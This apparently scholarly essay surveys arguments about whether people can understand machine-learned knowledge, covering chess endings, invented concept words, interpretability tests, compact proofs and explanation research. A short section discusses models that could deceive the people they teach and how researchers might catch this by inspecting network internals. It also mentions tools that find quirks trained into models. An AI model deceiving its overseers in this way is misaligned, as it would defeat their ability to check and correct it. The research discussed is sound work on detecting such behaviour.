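Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to grasp it intuitively. A later paper illustrates the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can calculate how many corners and edges it has and describe its symmetries, but probably none of them can picture one as they picture a cube. Similarly, quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but physicists still find it bewildering. So scientists might find the truth about consciousness even if it would always bewilder us.

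*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) argues that people can extend both abilities. Instruments turn X-rays and ultrasound into something people can see or hear. Writing adds to memory, and mathematics and computers make it possible to model the climate, which no scientist could do in their head. Scientists also pool what they know. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but according to the paper, physicists collectively do.

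Metaphors help with intuition, and people can build new ones on old ones. The solar system was once hard to accept, but Isaac Newton made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired horizontally from a very high mountain. Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics at first, but after years of practice, physicists often know what sort of answer to expect before they calculate it, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why.

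Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might well have reported that humans had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds and would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues therefore want anyone who declares something a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. No one could show that, but it is equally hard to show that some combination will always help. The aliens' mistake doesn't show it, because the story can only use a theory that people have found, even if there are others they never will.

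The reply works well against McGinn, but it doesn't answer much of the worry about machines. McGinn feared that people would never have the true theory. With a trained network, people already have an accurate representation of part of the world, but they can't grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry explicitly allow for this combination, and it is very close to what Schwartz says about top quarks. The network is worse than quantum mechanics in one respect. Physicists who find the quantum world bewildering can still work out new consequences from a few principles, but the bank's clerk has no principles to work from.

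Pooling knowledge doesn't settle whether people can understand what a network has learned, since a thousand specialists might each understand a small part of it without any of them understanding the whole.

### Never, or not in time

Boudry and colleagues doubt that science will hit a wall. They think it more likely to sink into a swamp, where each step takes more effort but progress never has to stop. They admit that one day nobody may be able to grasp some theories. Their picture is reassuring about the strong form of the pessimistic view, that no human could ever understand some of what machines know. It is less reassuring about the weak form, that no human will understand it in the time available. The story of the aliens doesn't reassure us about the weak form either, because people took about 40,000 years to prove the aliens wrong.

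McGinn holds the strong form, though about consciousness rather than machines. Chomsky holds it in general, since he is confident that some things are mysteries for humans but not about which ones. Schwartz leans towards it in his cat example, but he says only that some concepts "may" never be understandable. Yampolskiy holds both forms. He writes that some decisions of a superintelligence will never be explainable "even in principle", but later that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could succeed given infinite time. The mathematician David Mumford allowed for both in 2020 when he predicted that all future AI would be "hard to impossible to understand" (quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026).

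Other recent writers are more cautious. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility of mathematics that people can verify but "scarcely comprehend", and calls for research on machine concepts that nobody understands yet. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) addresses the weak form, arguing that institutions are already beginning to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine, in areas such as military logistics and financial risk. The danger it describes arises when a system is right often enough that people come to depend on it, even if the system isn't superintelligent.

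Deutsch could accept all of this, because his claim sets no time limit. But a bank or an army can't use an explanation that takes fifty years to arrive. The strong and weak forms of the view also need different evidence. People's failure to understand a machine can't by itself establish the strong form. The weak form is easier to test, because it depends on how quickly people can learn what a machine knows and how quickly machines learn more.

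## The view that machine knowledge can be taught, but only with new concepts and effort

How soon people learn what a machine knows depends partly on how well they are taught. Several researchers, whose position is between Deutsch's and Schwartz's, think people can learn much of what machines know, but only with new concepts and a lot of instruction, some of which may have to come from the machines.

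### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, studied this problem using chess endings. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a program that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in Toronto in 1977. It played the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had worked backwards through about four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table. The side with the queen can win from nearly all of them, and chess masters normally do. Thompson invited two international masters to try it against his program, and they repeatedly failed to win from winning positions. Players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this ending, but the program kept doing so. The masters wanted to know the idea behind this defence, and Thompson could only tell them that the moves were in the table.

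A person could play from Thompson's table too. At 400 positions a page it would fill 10,000 pages, but looking up a move is easy. However, the table gives no reasons for its moves. A program at the other extreme stores only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the end. Van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that a person can easily check that such a program is correct, but can't run it in their head for more than a few moves because there is too much to remember. Michie's "human window" is the range of programs between these extremes that a person can both understand and carry out.

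One program of this kind might group positions by features that players recognize and recommend a move for each group. Another might divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and look ahead only as far as the next goal. If a player asked why it had made a move, the goal would be a useful answer.

Van Emden and Vellino add that such programs need only moderate amounts of memory and calculation, so the cheapest computer that could play the ending would probably use one. This suggests that a machine short of resources might arrive at concepts without anyone asking for them. But they admit that even the cheapest computer on the market can now hold Thompson's whole table, and their argument doesn't imply that people would recognize the concepts that save the most memory and calculation.

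Michie's main concern was safety. After a Dutch steelworks automated a rolling mill in 1975, its output fell because the operators didn't understand what the computer was doing and intervened too late. Michie and Johnston wrote, "People's mental structures cannot be changed, so we must change the machines'." They were happy to leave a scheduling program as a black box, but for difficult or dangerous jobs they wanted designers to give up some performance for transparency.

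That is good advice if a program inside the window can do the job. Michie treated whether one can as a question to answer for each task. Such programs exist for chess endings, but nobody has written one that recognizes faces as well as a neural network does.

### Three grades of learning

In 1988 Michie proposed grading machine learning by what people can get out of it as well as by how accurate it is. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his three grades:

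- **Weak:** the machine's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the machine also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a rule.
- **Ultra-strong:** the machine also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the data.

The bank's network is a weak learner. If it could also print out an accurate rule for deciding on loans, it would be a strong one. To show that it was ultra-strong, the bank would have to teach the rule to some clerks, give others the old loan records to study, and see which group did better on new applicants. The second group is needed for comparison because clerks learn something from old records anyway. Printing the rule might not be enough, since Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that people did worse with some machine-learned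 rules than when they learned alone.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies these grades to machines that make discoveries. Ross King worked on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own experiments. He argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central goal for such systems. He thinks the strongest test is whether scientists taught by the machine can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. A mathematician and a biologist may need different explanations of the same discovery, so the machine should adapt to what each of them knows. It might give one a formula and the other a set of pictures, with examples of where the principle fails. The AI research papers that Schwartz looks forward to admiring without understanding would fail King's test.

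### Concepts that only machines have

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with the shared concepts in the overlap. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a possible example of a concept that only a machine has. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, and went on to win. The three researchers suspect that AlphaGo had recognized a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of, and they say that nobody has yet understood it.

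Hewitt and colleagues also think that human and machine concepts overlap less than they seem to. OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Because the name is familiar, readers can easily assume that the neuron responds to exactly what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

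Michie wanted to fit machines to people's existing concepts, whereas Kim and her colleagues want people to learn new ones as well. Learning new concepts is not unusual, since chess players had to develop concepts such as the fork and the pin. Kim also helped teach four top grandmasters some concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

Suppose part of the bank's network responds strongly to applicants whose income varies a lot but who have never paid their rent late. Loan officers have no word for these applicants, so they might call them "bobbers". They could then ask whether bobbers are safer borrowers than people with steady wages, or whether a bobber with three children is still a good risk.

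People could also manage without a new word by repeating the description every time. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing language may be able to describe any machine concept, though perhaps at great length. They reply that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time, and could not have formed words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to invent words, but a weaker claim than the one in their title. A long description may be merely tiresome or may make a concept impossible to use, depending on how much a person can keep in mind at once.

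A useful word also has to leave out the right amount of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" is too general to tell us much. Likewise, the clerk's printout of every weight has too much detail, and the statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is true but too vague to be much use.

### Three invented words

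Hewitt and colleagues tested their idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and used pairs of preferred and rejected answers to adjust that word's numbers until prompts containing it tended to produce the preferred kind of answer. They changed nothing else in the model.

One new word was for controlling length. When the researchers asked Gemma in ordinary English for answers of several hundred words, it never produced the right length on their test prompts, but with the new word it often did. A second word was for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. The new word made its guesses much more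 varied.

Those two words helped people convey a human concept to a machine, while the third went from machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between those it scored highest and those it scored lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to provide a recipe, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

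The researchers learned that Gemma likes flowery writing and dislikes refusals. This can be said in ordinary English, which somewhat undermines the idea that people need new words to understand it. The new word helped the researchers find out what Gemma preferred. A stranger concept might have been harder to translate, but this experiment doesn't show that any such concepts exist.

### Learning from the model in conversation

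*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should do some of the teaching. In "agentic interpretability", a model talks with a person, works out what they know and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to them. The person comes to understand better how the model behaves. In most other methods, researchers examine the inside of a network without its help.

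Kim and colleagues base their proposal on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite manage alone but can manage with help. They imagine a chess model teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. The model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that are slightly too hard, and answers the player's questions. Without information about the player, the model would have to guess what to explain.

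They suggest measuring success by asking people to predict the model's concept in new cases. A concept is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and an output *y* and gives a value *c*. For example, *c* might be "yes" if the model would rate *y* as a good answer to *x*, and "no" otherwise. The learner predicts a value *ĉ* for each new case, and the score is how often *ĉ* equals *c*. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether the network will treat each of 50 new applicants as a bobber. If the officer is right 31 times before the lesson and 43 times on a similar set afterwards, the officer has probably learned something.

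When nobody can look up the correct value of *c*, researchers would have to measure something more practical, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. If the aim is to improve the model rather than learn from it, they can check whether it does what people want more often after the conversation. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve without anyone understanding it better.

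Every conversation is different, so these experiments would be expensive and hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing the methods. That would be much cheaper, but a language model can take in a whole textbook at once, so a lesson that works for it may be useless to a person.

### Olah's conjecture

Teaching may get harder as machines improve. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work internally, conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder again once they pass it. In his view, a mediocre network has muddled concepts, a better one has clear concepts much like those people use, and a superhuman one has increasingly alien concepts. evhub (2019) describes Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with him, but warns that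 the account is an interpretation.

Hewitt and colleagues later made a similar prediction. They accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen as machines become superhuman, because "we do not yet know how to do what we can't". However, AlphaZero already played chess far better than any human when the grandmasters learned from it, so some of what a superhuman machine knows can still be taught.

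They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer, and nobody knows how to reason about why. But this sensitivity may be a defect rather than a sign of an advanced concept. The conjecture is also hard to test on a model as a whole, since the same model can be superhuman at one task and poor at another.

### Teachers that mislead

A model that knows what a person believes is well placed to teach them, but also to deceive them. Kim and colleagues agree that their method may be wrong for a model that successfully deceives people, and they recommend examining the network directly when the stakes are high. In 2025 they thought most advanced models were still cooperative enough to learn from, and they wanted people to catch up while that lasted.

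They also suggest talking to a model while switching parts of its network off or turning them up, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it. A long conversation would also give it more chances to contradict itself. This could work only if the researchers already understand the network well enough to notice when the story is false.

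An honest model can mislead people too. Kim and colleagues say models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly, just as native speakers often can't explain the grammar of their language. They hope a person and a model can work out the reasons together by trying new cases. King warns that a language model's explanation of a discovery may be persuasive without being faithful, and wants explanations tied to the evidence and reasoning behind the result.

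Testing people's predictions will expose many bad explanations, because someone who believes them will get new cases wrong. But a clerk who had learned the bank's old three-line rule would do very well on such a test even if the rule were not a faithful explanation.

### Names that don't explain

The other main objection is that giving something a name doesn't explain it. Loan officers can call some applicants bobbers without knowing why those applicants repay their loans. People can also use a new word without learning anything from it. Anyone who types Gemma's word for variety gets more varied answers, whether or not they know what the word's numbers do.

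Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They regard naming a concept as a first step that makes it easier to ask questions about it and combine it with others. They recommend starting with concepts just beyond what people already understand. They count a new word as a success if people can do something useful with it, such as asking for shorter answers that are still good by the model's standards.

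King's standard is higher. He thinks a new concept becomes scientifically useful only when it summarizes observations, supports correct predictions, helps explain things and survives experimental tests. "Bobber" might meet this standard. The loan officers might discover that most bobbers live on tips and save money in good months to cover the bad ones. They could then predict that bobbers without savings are worse risks, and test this. They would have learned something about borrowers, even if they still didn't know how the network identified bobbers.

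## What would count as understanding?

Whether these loan officers understand the network depends on the test. They can pick out bobbers and say which ones are good risks, but they would need hours of arithmetic to work out a single score. Researchers use at least five tests of understanding, and a person can pass some and fail others. Two people may therefore agree about everything the officers can do and still disagree about whether the officers understand the network.

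### Five tests on a hoist

Suppose a hoist on a building site lifts two crates at a time, one on the left and one on the right, and must not lift more than a total of 100 kg. Every crate weighs a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 100, so there are 10,000 possible loads. Engineers train a small network to block overloads, but it learns a slightly wrong rule. The network adds the left crate's weight to nine-tenths of the right crate's weight and blocks the load if the result is over 100. It gets 9,540 loads right and lets 460 overloads through. For example, a load with 30 kg on the left and 75 kg on the right weighs 105 kg but scores 97.5, so the network allows it.

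One test is whether a person can do the system's calculations by hand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's weights and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the hoist's network. Crates of 60 and 45 kg score 60 + 40.5 = 100.5, so the network blocks them. The calculations for one loan in the bank's network would take fifteen hours, so that network passes only if fifteen hours is a reasonable time. Lipton also notes that a model can be very large even though each case needs only a few steps. For example, a tree of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions even though each applicant answers only ten.

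Passing this test doesn't take much understanding. Like Searle's man with the rule book, a worker could score loads all day without noticing that the rule lets overloads through.

Another test, much like the one Kim and colleagues suggested, is whether a person can predict what the system will do with new cases. In the version *ConSim* (2025) describes, people first study some cases along with the system's outputs. A person can do well on this test with a false account, as with the bank's old three-line rule. Someone who believed that the hoist's network simply added the two weights would predict 95.4% of its decisions correctly, and ten random loads would probably not expose the mistake. The examiner would have to choose loads just over 100 kg with the heavier crate on the right.

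A what-if question starts from a case the person already knows. For example, the network let through 30 kg on the left and 75 kg on the right, and the person is asked what it would have done if the crates had been swapped. It would have scored them at 75 + 27 = 102 and blocked them, but someone who thinks it adds the weights would expect no change. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez gives the example of a man who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. The man knows why it is warming, but Páez doesn't think he understands why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted as violently as Krakatoa did in 1883.

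Computer scientists call their version of this test counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) grades an explanation by its generality, or how widely it helps people infer what the model would do with other inputs, and its precision, or how often those inferences are correct. Suppose someone explains that the hoist's network blocked a load because both crates weighed more than 60 kg. People can then correctly predict the result for any other pair of crates that both weigh more than 60 kg, but the explanation doesn't help them predict the result for crates of 30 and 75 kg. People can also guess many answers without an explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it, and counts only the improvement.

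*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used what-if questions to test three tools that read a language model's activations. In one case, Gemma had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The program named the two inputs "max" and "min". With the names changed to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

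The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing that changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked one tool in detail, and its output contained the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. The same tools had been useful in earlier experiments, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and then looked for it. Finding a planted quirk may be easier than explaining an ordinary mistake.

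Michie and King set a different test, which is whether people do the task better after learning from the machine. On the hoist, a worker who learns the network's rule perfectly and applies it will be right 95.4% of the time, while one who ignores the network and adds up the weights will always be right. The test measures whether the machine's knowledge is worth having as well as whether the person has it. It therefore suits chess, where the machine is better than the people learning from it, but it is a poor test for finding a machine's faults. Knowing the network's rule is still useful, because a foreman who always puts the heavier crate on the left cuts the overloads that get through from 4.6% to 2.2% of all loads.

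The last test is to give a short proof of how well the system performs. Someone who knows nothing about the hoist's network can prove that it is 95.4% accurate by running it on all 10,000 loads, but someone who knows the rule can give a much shorter proof. The network ignores a tenth of the right crate's weight, which is 10 kg at most, so it can be wrong only when the total is between 101 and 110 kg. There are 955 such loads, so the network must be right at least 90.45% of the time. This guarantee is about five points below the true accuracy because the proof counts all 955 loads as mistakes, and the network gets more than half of them right.

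### Short proofs about small networks

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

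The researchers then worked out how the networks did it. A transformer has a component called attention, which sets how much each item in the input counts. In these networks, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually got most of it. The network then copied whatever it was attending to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the longest proof simply tries them all. A shorter one uses the fact that the network consists of a few separate parts whose effects combine in a simple way. To be sure that the network is right about 50, 12, 7, 31, it is enough to check sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, which contain at most three different numbers. Many inputs share the same simpler sequences, so there are far fewer to check. Still shorter proofs put similar sequences into groups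 and check only the worst case in each group. The researchers tried 102 strategies altogether, including these:

| Proof | Calculations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check the worst case in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

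The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same type. The better their simplified description fitted a network, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee. So a short proof with a good guarantee is evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a merely plausible explanation would not produce one.

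Gross and colleagues could not get both a very short proof and a good guarantee, mainly because their description of each part of a network was slightly off, and the errors had no pattern that they could find. Suppose the hoist's network worked in ten stages, and each moved the score up or down by 1 kg for no known reason. These errors would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 3 kg. But a proof has to allow for all ten going the same way, which makes 10 kg. In a real network, later stages can also magnify the errors of earlier ones. When they simplified three of the network's tables of weights separately, the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They could have found the actual error by multiplying the tables together, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work.

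The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, part of the reason a network works may have no simple explanation, which is roughly what Deutsch's critics need to show. The idea is still a conjecture based on very small networks. They suggest that it may help to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case.

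*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using short proofs to grade explanations, since this favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Short proofs are less useful for testing people's understanding, because a computer does the millions of calculations and a person could accept the proof's guarantee without understanding the network.

The method has helped with one disagreement. Two teams had given different explanations of networks that combine rearrangements, for example by working out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They then found a structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked. This let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, three times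 as fast as trying every input. The speedup is modest, and the new explanation may still be missing something about the other networks.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add numbers as on a clock with 59 hours (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024). Earlier researchers had explained everything except one layer, which they could describe only by listing what it did with every input. Yip and colleagues found that this layer in effect finds the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one from each neuron. This let them calculate a limit on the layer's errors without trying every pair of numbers.

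All these networks are tiny, and people had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work, using a tool that breaks up the activations of many layers into simpler features. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for some single layers but none for the whole model, because the features affect one another too much. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower statements about a transformer's attention, which hold for a limited range of inputs around one example. Nobody is close to a short proof about a model like Kimi K3.

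### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Most of these tests are about the computation inside the machine, but Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* is about understanding the pattern in the world. It starts with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which two types of coin stand for two groups of people. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put as part of a fairly small minority. People can learn from this without knowing what programming language the simulation is written in or where each coin went. But the model can't explain why any actual city is segregated until there is evidence that people there move for this sort of reason. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and thinks it limits understanding much more than opacity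 does.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks. One of them, Deep Patient, learned from the records of 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Its success shows that medical records contain enough information to predict these diseases, but doesn't explain why anyone gets them. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient has been tested does little to help predict the disease. If so, the network was relying on doctors' decisions to order tests as well as on signs of disease.

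A second network recognizes skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is good evidence of cancer, so the network can help a doctor explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. A third network used photographs from a dating site to pick which of two people was gay. With five pictures of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up on grooming and the way people pose for dating sites, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

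According to Sullivan, these networks are equally opaque, yet people can learn much more about the world from the skin cancer network than from the one that judges faces. So something other than opacity must explain the difference. That seems right, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. If people could see exactly which features the face network used, they would know how much of its success came from grooming. Sullivan accepts that people need to know something about how a network works, and that this makes methods for highlighting the parts of a picture it relies on important. So the disagreement with Räz and Beisbart is partly about how much people need to know.

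### Simplifications that are good enough

A customer like Anna would rather have a simple explanation that is roughly right than a list of 5,440 weights. A popular method called LIME can produce such an explanation. It runs the network on many slightly altered copies of her application and finds a simple weighted sum that gives similar results. The sum might show that her repayments counted for a lot and her age for almost nothing.

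Critics object that this is only a rationalization, because the weighted sum works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that the same is true of many good scientific models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases. Leaving out the attraction makes the calculation easier, and students also learn from the omission that the attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Similarly, when a LIME explanation gives Anna's age a weight of zero, she learns that she can ignore her age.

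Páez goes further. Philosophers have traditionally held that an explanation must be true, and Páez doesn't think people can give true explanations of the decisions of very opaque networks. But understanding doesn't always require strict truth. A subway map makes the subway easier to understand by changing the distances and the positions of the tunnels, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and connections.

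The comparison with science also shows that explanations of networks often lack stated limits. Physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working. Páez wants simplified models of AI systems to come with equally clear limits, since people who don't know them may be misled. For example, the statement that the hoist's network adds the weights correctly predicts what the network does with every load up to 100 kg and every load over 110 kg. It is an excellent lossy explanation if that range is stated, but otherwise a worker might trust the network with the loads it gets wrong.

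Páez is also less impressed than Fleisher by methods like LIME. People who change the inputs and watch the outputs can form rough generalizations about a system, but Páez thinks real what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the system works. On this view, Anna needs a simplified picture of the whole network to properly understand her refusal.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers think people can often do without such understanding. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can be justified in trusting a computer simulation they can't follow, as long as a reliable process produced it. Their evidence for reliability includes tests of the program, its past record and the judgment of experts. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want to interpret a system for some further purpose, such as finding out whether it discriminates, and that they can often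 achieve that purpose more directly. For example, an auditor could compare the bank's decisions about men and women without examining the model's weights.

On this view, people may be able to understand machines but often don't need to. That is surely right for the supermarket's lettuce orders. But a record of reliability covers only the conditions in which people collected it. Suppose a new crew at the building site always puts the heavier crate on the right. Overloads that get through would rise from 4.6% to 7% of all loads. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted this increase, but nobody could have predicted it from the old test results alone. In a real case that Sullivan mentions, the skin cancer network learned mainly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin.

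Nobody can test everything that might change, and understanding a system helps people decide what to test. A defender of reliability is right that the engineers should have tested the hoist with heavy crates on the right, and the skin cancer network on all kinds of skin. Reliability also doesn't help Anna much. Even if the bank's network is right about 95% of applicants, she needs to know something about her own case to argue that she is in the other 5%.

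Páez adds that neither a good record nor a clear explanation is enough to make people trust a system, because trust also depends on what they stand to lose. Two doctors with the same information about a network may reasonably make different decisions about using it.

### The feeling of understanding

People often feel they understand something when they would fail all five tests. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these things work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, apparently because trying to explain the things showed many people that they had mistaken familiarity for understanding.

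An explanation can also influence people when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, an experimenter asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first with five pages. Without a reason, 60% agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, but adding "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new, raised it to 93%. When the request was for twenty pages, the uninformative reason had no effect, with 24% agreeing whether or not they heard it, while being in a rush still raised the figure to 42%.

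Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. Thirty people used an app that recommended meals with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Real explanations can also make people trust a system too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people make decisions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If the participants had understood why the AI made each recommendation, the explanations should have helped them notice when it was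 wrong.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured confidence and understanding separately. They showed 28 volunteers answers that the language model GPT-4 gave to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related ones, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy, which would be about 50% by guessing, rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

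The explanations helped most when they stated a principle that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that had little to do with the model's next answer. They still conclude that explanations help people predict what a model will do, but on these figures the help is very small, and far smaller than the volunteers seem to have believed.

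Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, which gained much more from the explanations than people did. On average, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. Researchers who save money by using a language model in place of a person, as in *ConSim*, may therefore greatly overestimate how much people would learn.

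## Does working memory set the limit?

Language models may learn more from explanations than people do partly because they can take in so much at once. People rely on working memory, which holds far less. Someone who adds 79 and 86 in their head works out that 9 and 6 make 15, then has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. If working memory is very small, and people can understand only what they can hold in it together, they won't be able to understand an explanation with too many connected parts, however well it is put.

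### Seven, four or three

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described three kinds of experiment in which people reached a limit of about seven. They could sort tones of different pitch into only about seven categories, repeat a list of about seven random words or digits, and see at a glance how many objects were in a group of up to about seven. Miller suspected that the shared number was a coincidence. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, thinks Miller's most important contribution may have been the idea of a chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. The letters FBICIAUSA are nine items to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations and three to someone who does.

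Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, had already lowered the limit to three to five chunks in his review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). Miller told Cowan by email that even in the 1950s he had suspected that people reached seven by combining the start of a list, which they had rehearsed, with an echo of its end. He also recalled Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, saying that Miller had the right idea but the wrong number.

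One common way to measure working memory is to flash some coloured squares on a screen, hide them, then show them again with one marked. The viewer says whether the marked square has changed colour. A person who can hold *k* of the *N* squares will know the answer *k*/*N* of the time and guess otherwise. Let *H* be the share of changed squares the person calls changed, and *C* the share of unchanged squares the person calls unchanged. When we add *H* and *C*, the guesses cancel out, which leaves *k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1). Someone who scores 75% on both with eight squares can hold 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4.

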